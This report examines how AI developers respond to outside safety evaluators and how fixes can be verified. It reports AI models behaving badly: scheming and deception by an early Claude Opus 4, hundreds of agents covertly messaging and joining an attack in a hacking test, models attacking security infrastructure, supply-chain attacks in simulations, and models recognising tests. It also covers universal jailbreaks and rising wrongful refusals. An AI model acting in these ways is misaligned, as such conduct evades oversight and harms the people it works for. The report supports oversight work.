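METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, though it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. It based its agreement partly on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared some useful evidence, but METR did not think this was enough on its own.

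To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model can automate research. A reassuring survey is weak evidence, perhaps twice as likely if the model can't do it as if it can, so the reader's estimate falls to about 5%. METR's tests and the months of uneventful public use are much stronger evidence, perhaps 20 times as likely if the model can't do it. If this evidence is independent of the survey, the estimate falls to about 0.3%. Without the survey, which was Anthropic's main evidence, the estimate would have been about 0.6%, which is nearly the same conclusion.

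The outside evidence also lowered METR's severity ratings, which depend on whether an issue threatens the main conclusion. METR said that without that evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues as critical if the answers weren't good enough. Someone who saw only "significant" in a log could easily conclude that the survey was a fairly good basis for the decision.

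This is a serious limitation for release decisions, because a model can't have months of uneventful public use before it is released. If Anthropic used the same survey to decide whether to release its next model, the same flaws could be critical. METR relied on this kind of evidence in March too, when it said it would have been less confident about sabotage risk if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A finding about a developer's method should therefore stay open for the next model, even if it made no difference to the last one.

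According to Axios, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had more capable models by then, so the change doesn't show that METR was wrong to agree with the earlier estimate. METR had rated its open issues by whether they threatened the "very low" conclusion, so someone would need to rate them again under the new one.

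### Anthropic's right to veto the reviews

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing any of its 2026 reviews. The two had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. But METR disclosed that Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, because the review process was still a pilot. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people might have noticed if a review never appeared.

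Anthropic seems to have used its control lightly. It made no changes to the pilot review, and METR said the process did not alter its conclusions or tone. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. There were no redactions in May.

This is a good record, but METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews, so nobody has seen how Anthropic would respond if METR thought that conclusion was wrong. There is no sign that the veto made METR hold anything back, though readers would find it hard to tell if it had.

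METR wrote in both March and May that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Anthropic still had the veto when METR reviewed the company's August risk report, but had given it up by October, when METR began working inside the company under the new terms.

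## How developers have answered other outside evaluators

Developers have publicly answered few outside findings. Apart from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the best-documented cases involve Anthropic or OpenAI. In these cases the developer changed something, rejected the finding with reasons, pointed to a later version of the model, redacted the evidence, or gave no public answer. These responses don't match the five dispositions exactly. Redaction, for example, limits who learns about a finding but doesn't settle what the developer will do about it.

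| Case | Finding | Developer's answer | Could outsiders check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | An early version schemed and deceived often | Anthropic released a later version and said it had mostly fixed the problem | Apollo published no retest with the release |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | OpenAI's tests of the model had gaps | OpenAI acted on half of the recommendations and explained three refusals | METR checked the answers to its own |
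| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack | OpenAI paused some training and began rewriting its safety framework | Not item by item |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic's weapons assessment relied on few experts | None known | There was nothing to check |
| Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Progress had roughly doubled in speed | Anthropic agreed in part and redacted most of the key evidence | Only METR could |

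### Accepted and changed

OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss once people had downloaded it, so it had to deal with any serious findings before releasing the model in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even after OpenAI had retrained the model for biology and hacking, it did worse than OpenAI's o3. The company had rated o3 below "High" in both fields. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

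OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave them a draft of the paper, some nonpublic details of the training data and tests, and a one-hour question session. OpenAI also limited their recommendations. According to METR (2025), each recommendation had to concern further tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. These limits made the recommendations easier to act on, but they also excluded the biggest possible objection, that the model should not be released.

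In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI said that the reviewers had made 22 recommendations and that it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For instance, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting, updated a virology test, and separated questions the model had refused from those it had got wrong.

METR then compared OpenAI's answers with the published paper, which outside evaluators rarely get to do. METR had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. Of the 17, METR counted eight as implemented and OpenAI had counted nine, possibly because OpenAI included the one that METR considered only partly addressed.

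That recommendation was to publish clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI listed it as implemented, but METR found no clear criteria in the published paper. When METR raised the problem again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them. Setting thresholds in advance helps stop a company from changing them after it sees the results, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept to its thresholds without knowing what they were.

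OpenAI's and METR's totals are also inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made only five. But if METR marked six as urgent and the reviewers marked 12 in total, SecureBio and Kang must have marked six, one more than they made. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, or the two organizations may have classified some differently. A numbered list showing who made each recommendation would have resolved the discrepancy.

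METR was also fairly lenient in checking one of its requests. It had asked for graphs showing how biology and hacking scores changed as the model was given more computation per question, and it counted the request as met although it had found such graphs for only one test.

OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. It asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because it considers drafts confidential. METR said its conclusions didn't change, but comparing drafts is one of the most direct ways to see whether a recommendation had any effect.

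OpenAI made larger changes after the Hugging Face incident, but they are harder to connect to particular findings. METR and Redwood Research published their investigation on August 26. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another during a hacking test had been exchanging messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

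OpenAI had already announced on August 18 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it was also holding back its largest planned training run. So at first it was apparently responding to the incident rather than to METR's published report, though it may have known some of the investigators' findings earlier. It restarted the large run on August 28, two days after the report appeared. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an answer to each of the investigators' findings, so outsiders can't tell which problems it considered fixed when it resumed.

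### Rejected with reasons

OpenAI explained why it declined three urgent recommendations on gpt-oss. The explanations are short but specific enough for an outsider to dispute.

The first recommendation was to let the model attempt each task several times in every test and count only the best attempt. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little improvement from doing so in the others. OpenAI may have been right, but outsiders would have needed the retrained model to check.

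The second was to stop using ProtocolQA, which asks a model to correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, when deciding whether a model was "High" in biology. A reviewer thought the test covered real troubleshooting poorly, but OpenAI kept it, arguing that it provided a unique safety signal. Keeping it was convenient for OpenAI, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten expert baselines. But o3 and the retrained gpt-oss also fell short of the expert threshold on OpenAI's new troubleshooting test, so the company had other evidence for its conclusion.

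The third concerned refusals. If closed models such as o3 refuse dangerous questions that an open model answers, the open model could add more risk than a comparison of their abilities suggests. A reviewer wanted OpenAI to estimate this by scoring closed models zero whenever they refused. OpenAI replied that closed models had generally not refused the harmless substitute questions in its tests, so the calculation would reveal little. This was a good reason to skip the calculation, but it didn't resolve the reviewer's concern. If the substitute questions don't cause refusals, the tests can't measure how much an open model helps someone whose real questions a closed model would refuse.

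OpenAI's model card gives no reasons for rejecting the other eight recommendations, which were less urgent. OpenAI did give METR reasons for the METR recommendations it had declined.

A developer can also accept an evaluator's result but dispute its importance. SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better on biology tasks than DeepSeek's R1-0528, the strongest open model available for comparison at the time. This suggested that releasing gpt-oss could make open models more dangerous. OpenAI then tested two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

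Comparing gpt-oss with the newer models was fair, since those models were already public. SecureBio's comparison had also favored gpt-oss, because nobody had retrained R1-0528. But OpenAI did the follow-up comparison itself. The reasoning would also be risky as a general rule, because each developer could justify its release by pointing to the last company's, and open models could become much more dangerous through a series of small steps.

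### Answered by a later model version

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version, publicly or internally. Apollo had found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

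Anthropic did not dispute the findings, which resembled what its own staff had seen. It attributed the behavior largely to the early version's tendency to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, the text that sets how a model behaves in a particular product. Anthropic said further training had mostly corrected this, but the system card contained no Apollo test of the released version to confirm it.

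Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such unfavorable advice. It also partly followed the advice by releasing a different version from the one Apollo had tested. But Apollo had also advised against using the tested version internally, and outsiders generally can't see which versions a company's employees use.

This kind of answer is likely to be common because developers keep training a model while evaluators test it. An evaluator who starts early gives the developer more time to fix problems, but the developer can then reply that the findings are out of date. If the evaluator waits for the final version, the findings will apply to the product, but the developer may have only a few days to act on them before release.

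### Answered with redactions

On November 5, 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks and was very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It thought the use of AI in research had probably caused most of the acceleration.

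METR had unusually good evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of this evidence, which included test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next year, but warned that its view had changed several times during the assessment.

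The acceleration matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold already. METR also said Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration overall, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

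Progress can become twice as fast without AI having doubled its pace, because other factors may account for part of the increase. Suppose AI was responsible for 60% of the increase. AI alone would then have made progress 1.6 times as fast if the overall pace doubled, and 2.2 times as fast if it tripled. METR's range includes values on both sides of the twofold threshold, and the redacted evidence might have helped readers narrow that range.

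Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied the day METR published. As Responsible Scaling Officer, he is one of the two executives who approve the company's risk reports. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to tell exactly how much. He did not respond to METR's criticism of the August report, but he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

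McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on grounds of competition and safety, but called them a tradeoff that Anthropic was still weighing.

That defense is stronger for research techniques than for estimates of speed, and Scripps News reported that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. An estimate of total speed would seem to help competitors much less than a description of how Anthropic achieved it, but some estimates could indirectly reveal the causes, for instance by showing how much of the acceleration came from better algorithms.

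METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. According to Scripps News, METR's staff disagreed about some points, so a second opinion would be useful. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. If Congress kept the report confidential, it could review the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

McCandlish said the project began well before Anthropic's program for embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The project is therefore not a good guide to how Anthropic will use its redaction rights in that program.

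Redactions can also do little harm. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 went through a similar review. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the report had left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought such a review was acceptable for a public report that METR did not intend as strong formal oversight. METR's November report had a more important role because its findings were relevant to whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds.

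### No known answer

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined Anthropic's conclusion that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Using only public evidence, they agreed that the conclusion was probably correct, but they doubted that Anthropic's method would be good enough for more capable models.

The reviewers' main concern was that the conclusion depended on the judgment of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also saw no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had tested the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although outsiders had received a near-final version to test for other dangers.

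One objection would have been fairly easy to resolve. In a test of designing RNA sequences, human participants could work for two to three hours, while the model had a limit of one million tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources. They priced the model's tokens at about $50 and comparable specialists' time at $150 to $250 an hour, or $300 to $750 for the task. Anthropic could have raised the token limit and checked whether the model's score improved. A higher score would have shown that the published result understated what the model could do.

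Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly, though it may have changed its tests without announcing it. It hadn't commissioned the review and had no obligation to respond. One of the reviewers' proposals, repeating a test with a higher limit, is a small job, and Anthropic could have published the result in a sentence. Their other proposals, such as recruiting more experts, would take longer.

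Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published a reply to any specific finding by an outside evaluator, though they may reply privately. Google and Meta did give METR access for its Frontier Risk Report, and METR lists xAI among the companies that have provided access and free use of their models.

### What private findings could change

OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations about gpt-oss, but this doesn't show how often developers accept outside advice, because outsiders don't know how many unpublished reviews there are. If OpenAI had received another 22 recommendations in a private review and acted on only two, its overall rate would be 13 out of 44, or about 30%. If it had acted on 20, the rate would be about 70%.

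The public cases are also unlikely to be typical, because developers could have blocked some of the reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic commented on their review of its August risk report, but if a developer used a veto to hide an embarrassing finding, the case would probably never become public. Developers may also fix many problems quietly, because publishing a reply takes time or would reveal a working attack. The public record could therefore make developers look either better or worse than they are.

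None of these cases includes the hardest kind of disagreement, in which a developer publicly releases a model while an outside evaluator is still advising against releasing that same version. Claude Opus 4 came closest, but Apollo's advice against release concerned an earlier version. These cases therefore give little indication of what a developer would do if an evaluator told it, just before a release, that the finished model was too dangerous.

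## How to verify that an AI finding has been fixed

Developers sometimes report fixes that nobody outside the company has checked. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified OpenAI's reported fixes to its monitoring system, according to CNA. In April, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5.5 system card that a configuration issue had prevented the UK AI Security Institute from verifying the final version of a safeguard. Aviation distinguishes resolved problems from closed ones, and an AI developer's log could similarly mark a fix as "reported" until an evaluator confirms it.

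Confirming a fix is harder in a model than in ordinary software. A model can refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. A fix may stop the reported attack but not a close variant, and the problem may return in the next model. A model may also recognize the retest and behave better during it.

### How many clean attempts are enough

Suppose a developer retrains the virus filter that failed in 5% of attempts, and the evaluator then makes *n* new attempts without getting through. If the filter's true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is exactly 5%:

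Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a user at that rate succeeds within 14 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% | 88% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 51% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4% |

Twenty clean attempts are weak evidence of a repair, because a filter that fails almost 14% of the time, nearly three times the original rate, could produce them by luck. Ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 59 clean attempts, and even those show only that the filter is probably better than it was.

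Requiring a test with no failures can reject an adequate fix. If the two sides agree that the failure rate must be below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 clean attempts. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets that standard but would pass the test only 22% of the time. The two sides could instead allow at most one failure in 473 attempts, which rules out a 1% failure rate equally well and raises the filter's chance of passing to about 32%.

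Evaluators should choose the number of attempts beforehand. A filter that still fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a 59-attempt test. If the developer can keep asking for another test, the filter has a 39% chance of passing at least one of the first ten.

### When attempts resemble each other

These calculations assume independent attempts, but evaluators often take a few dangerous requests and reword each one many times. If the filter catches one wording, it will probably catch the others, so each rewording adds less information than a new request.

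Statisticians handle this with an *effective* number of attempts. For *n* attempts in groups of *m*, it is roughly n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If ρ is 0, the outcomes are unrelated. If it is 1, all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together. For 60 clean attempts made up of six requests with ten wordings each, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective attempts | Approximate upper bound |
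| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a clean retest, because every attempt had the same outcome, but the original test is more useful. If most of its 20 successes came from two or three requests, the correlation is high. Using sixty different requests would avoid the problem, though they take more work to write than ten versions each of six requests.

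### Setting up the retest

Before the retest, the evaluator and the developer could agree on a plan like this one:

| Step | What the evaluator does | Result needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the configuration | Records the exact versions and settings of the model and filter | They match what users will get |
| Replay the original cases | Repeats the 400 original attempts on the old filter and the new one | The attack works on the old filter and fails on the new one |
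| Try new variants | Makes 300 attempts with different requests that the developer hasn't seen | None gets through |
| Check for side effects | Asks 500 harmless biology questions with each filter | The new filter blocks few more than the old one |
| Repeat on later versions | Runs the test again when the model or filter changes | No attempt gets through |
| Apply the reopening rule | Follows up any success with a larger test | The larger test shows a rate below 1% |

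The configuration includes settings that users can change. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that a released model's safety can change with its inference mode and tests this by switching the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models on and off. A retest with thinking on therefore wouldn't cover customers who switch it off.

Replaying only the 20 attempts that got through can make an unchanged filter look fixed. If the filter fails at random, each of those attempts has only a 5% chance of getting through again, so an unchanged filter would stop all 20 about 36% of the time. Running the attempts on the old filter too guards against this mistake and shows whether something unrelated, such as a suspended account, is blocking the evaluator. The developer therefore has to keep the old version available.

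### Attacks the developer hasn't seen

There is good evidence from ordinary software that stopping the original attack isn't enough to fix a vulnerability. In 41% of the runs in *P2Patch* (2026), a security patch blocked the attack that had prompted it, but a different attack later exploited the same vulnerability. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set an attacker against a defender, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and succeeded anyway. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they don't give a failure rate for independent patches.

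Jailbreaks have a similar problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even an attack's most successful setting fails on some prompts where other settings succeed. A developer that patches only against the reported setting could leave the model vulnerable on those prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) limits its claim of a fix to the attack tested. OpenAI's automated testing found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many forbidden requests. With it, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards. After OpenAI added protections, the rate fell to 0% "for this attack". UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

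Three weeks after the system card came out, the nonprofit FAR.AI reported a much more reassuring result. It had tried 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, built by combining publicly documented techniques, and found no universal jailbreak (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The two results are compatible because UK AISI's experts could see how the safeguards classified their attempts, which real attackers can't, and OpenAI had worked on blocking their attacks before launch. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 of its attacks at random, so if they were independent, the upper bound on the share of such attacks that work is about 0.3%. This bound doesn't apply to attacks that an expert designs specifically for this model.

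A fix can also work on cases beyond those that prompted it. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) reports that a defense trained on some kinds of jailbreak also worked against four kinds that were not in its training. This result is encouraging, but it is not independent evidence because the researchers were testing their own method.

Once an evaluator shows new variants to the developer, the developer can train the filter on them. The next retest will then need different variants, so it makes sense for the evaluator to keep some back.

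### Checking for side effects

A developer could make the virus filter pass by blocking every question about viruses. Something similar but less drastic seems to have happened between two OpenAI models. On difficult biology prompts in the most severe category, GPT-5.2 avoided unsafe answers 90% of the time and GPT-5.4 96.1%, but wrongful refusals of harmless biology requests doubled from 15.2% to 30.4%. Someone who saw only the safety scores would have thought GPT-5.4 was simply the better model. By GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongful refusals had fallen to 1.1%, while the safety score had slipped to 94.3%, which OpenAI called a slight regression from GPT-5.5.

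A fix can also have dangerous side effects. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared two generations of models from four families. From one GPT generation to the next, text-only attacks became 4% less successful, but attacks combining text with images became 18% more successful. A text-only retest would have shown an improvement. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can pass one kind of assessment and fail another, so each concern needs its own check.

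### Later versions and reopening

A fixed problem can return when the developer trains a new model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and sampling error is unlikely to explain either.

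Newer models tend to be safer, but an evaluator can't use that general trend to determine whether a specific problem has returned. Among the 72 models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), those with later release dates generally had fewer violations, with a correlation of −0.61, though the trend wasn't steady in every family.

It helps to test every version. On OpenAI's hacking-related prompts from real use, GPT-5.4 violated policy 3.6% of the time, GPT-5.5 7.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.9%, before counting the separate filters. Comparing only GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed the worse result in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found the same pattern in the security of code written by models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. For some developers, the conclusion also depended on whether the researchers looked at one attempt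 per task or 50.

Replaying old attacks on a new version isn't enough to verify a fix. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) generated attacks separately for four generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 19% for Gemma 2, so the newer model appeared less safe. But attacks made for one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. An evaluator who only replayed old attacks on Gemma 3 could have concluded that it was quite safe. The study had only three runs per model, so its ranking of the generations is tentative.

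In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra and also beginning a new round of attacks, which is a sensible combination. Customers can also undo a fix by training the model further. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that models often refuse far fewer harmful requests after further training on data from a specialized field. A developer that lets customers retrain its model should therefore check whether the fix still works afterward.

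The reopening rule has to allow for chance. If any failure in 300 attempts reopened the finding, a good filter with a true failure rate of 0.5% would trigger the rule 78% of the time, so the plan calls for a larger test before reopening. But a single severe answer, such as a working protocol for growing a dangerous virus, should reopen the finding immediately.

### When the model recognizes the retest

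A model might behave differently because it is being tested, though a simple filter probably won't. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 wrote about possibly being in an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. The news site Forkast reported 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

Suppose an evaluator gets 59 clean results when retesting a finding about deception, but the model recognized 41% of the tests and would have behaved well in those whether or not the problem had been fixed. Only about 35 results are then informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5% to 8%. The bound could be higher still, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

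OpenAI had this difficulty when it turned the Hugging Face incident into a test. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security infrastructure instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests that simulated the original environment, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. But in simulations by UK AISI, according to Forkast, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software they rely on. It wrote malicious code, created fake identities and put malware into code repositories. If nobody had told Astra to attack, training may have corrected the behavior in one setting but not in the other.

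More realistic tests would help, because a model should be less likely to recognize a real conversation as a test. OpenAI now takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write a new final reply to each, and counts the violations. This method works best for common problems, since ordinary conversations contain few examples of rare attacks.

### Who should retest

The evaluator who found a problem is usually the best person to repeat the attack, because they know which details made it work and can tell whether the developer has fixed the cause. UK AISI did this with OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. It attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two organizations met about once a week from May until GPT-5's release in August.

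Evaluators who find one kind of weakness may keep looking for the same kind. They may also be inclined to defend their original severity rating, or to go easy on a developer they have worked with for months. For a severe finding, a second team should therefore write the new variants used to test the fix.

The developer can do much of the remaining work itself. It has the harmless questions that customers ask, and it can rerun old cases automatically on every new version. It should give the evaluator the individual results, not only a pass or fail. OpenAI said it had mitigated every finding from four private testing groups before it launched GPT-5.6, but a reader can't tell from that sentence how many attempts each retest involved.

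Some fixes can't be checked from outside. If the developer stopped testing its filter in March and says it has started again, the evaluator needs to see dated test records. Checking a fix to internal monitoring may also require access to the code. METR said in October 2026 that evaluators running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's (reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). An evaluator whose contract ends with the first report won't have access when the fix is ready, so the contract should include time for a retest.

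### Closing a finding about an argument

Correcting a sentence was enough to resolve the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey, but most weaknesses in a safety argument need more. They can be closed in one of three ways.

The developer can provide *new evidence*. If the objection is that "nearly all" rests on attacks by the developer's own staff, 300 clean attempts by outsiders would be a good response. The evaluator should say in advance what evidence would be convincing, then judge whether the developer has provided it. Someone other than the original critic can also make this judgment. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer examined an analysis of what happens when training accidentally rewards a model for what it writes in its reasoning. After discussing the analysis with staff at Redwood and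 OpenAI, the reviewer mostly agreed with it.

The developer can make a *narrower claim*, such as "the filter stopped all 300 attempts by two outside teams". This wording is more accurate than "nearly all", but it may no longer support the conclusion that the chatbot adds little to the risk of an epidemic. The evaluator should close the finding only after checking every conclusion that relied on the old wording. If the developer still needs the broader claim to justify releasing the model, the finding should stay open.

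Finally, the two sides can *record their disagreement*. The log would include both positions, the developer's decision, and what evidence would change either side's mind. The finding's status should be something like "closed without agreement", so nobody later thinks it was fixed. If the evaluator lacked the access to reach a view, the log should record that instead. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's reports on OpenAI will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

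The GPT-5.6 system card comes close to such a record, since it includes OpenAI's work on the reported jailbreaks and UK AISI's expectation that similar ones remain. UK AISI can check that expectation fairly easily by testing the model for them again.

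## What happened in fields where answering outside findings became compulsory

A duty to answer outside findings can lead to more replies, more repairs or less harm, and people easily mistake more replies for the other two. A regulator can count replies from its own files. Showing that a duty led to more repairs requires comparing the organizations it covers with similar ones it doesn't, or with their own earlier record. Showing that it prevented accidents is harder still, because accidents have many causes and the worst ones are rare.

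NASA has published little about what its duty to respond achieves. Four other regimes have produced some numbers, but only one has a good comparison group.

### Air-accident recommendations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the Federal Aviation Administration, to answer each one in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for anything adopted and detailed reasons for anything refused. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the response, and the Secretary reports to Congress every year on unfinished and refused airline recommendations,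 with an explanation for each missed date.

The NTSB decides when a recommendation is closed. According to its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, each one starts as "Open—Await Response". When the recipient replies, the NTSB judges whether the action taken or planned is good enough, and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied. Recipients can propose another solution, which the NTSB may accept or reject.

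A recommendation can also be closed without success. In July 2019, the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations from its list of most wanted improvements. It rated four as acceptable action, one as an acceptable alternative and one as better than it had asked for. It closed another as "unacceptable action", so the record shows that the recipient did not do what the NTSB wanted.

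Recipients eventually act on most recommendations. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, an old article, gives a success rate of almost 82% for more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967. That rate depends on whether the NTSB counts recommendations that are still open. For example, if it had issued 1,000 recommendations and closed 800, 656 of them acceptably, the rate would be 82% of closed recommendations but only 66% of all of them.

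The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reported that hundreds of recommendations wait for years while agencies debate whether the safety benefit is worth the cost, and that agencies never adopt many of them. After a military helicopter and an airliner collided in January 2025, NTSB board member Todd Inman said that several hundred aviation recommendations were open. The 90-day limit doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the reply, so the Secretary could meet it by refusing a recommendation and giving reasons.

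It is also unclear how many of the repairs happened because of the duty to reply. The NTSB asks all recipients to answer within 90 days, or 30 for urgent recommendations, but this law requires only the Secretary to reply. The 82% figure also covers companies and other recipients, and includes the years before Congress passed the original version of the law in January 1975. The NTSB's public database contains every recommendation, according to its *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*, so a researcher could compare the Secretary's record with that of other recipients. The comparison would need care, because a new federal regulation usually takes longer than a change to one company's manual.

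Flying has become much safer since 1967, and some of the NTSB's recommendations surely helped. But aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control also improved, and neither the success rate nor the number of replies shows how much of the gain in safety came from the duty to respond.

### Deadlines for repairing federal computers

The best evidence that a duty to answer outside findings led to more repairs comes from computer security. In 2015, the US Department of Homeland Security found that federal agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to fix known software flaws, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021), published by the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The department then ordered agencies to deal within 30 days with any critical flaw that its scans found on their internet-facing systems.

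The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Information Technology* (2020) that compliance with the order reached 87% by 2017. Over four years, agencies dealt with about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws (69%) within the 30 days. The department validated these repairs itself, so the figures don't rely on the agencies' own reports.

In November 2021, CISA started a public catalog of flaws that attackers were already using. Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, federal civilian agencies normally had two weeks to fix a recent flaw in the catalog and six months to fix an older one. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that couldn't fix a flaw in time had to take the affected equipment off its network. Agencies also had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive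 did not penalize them for missing deadlines.

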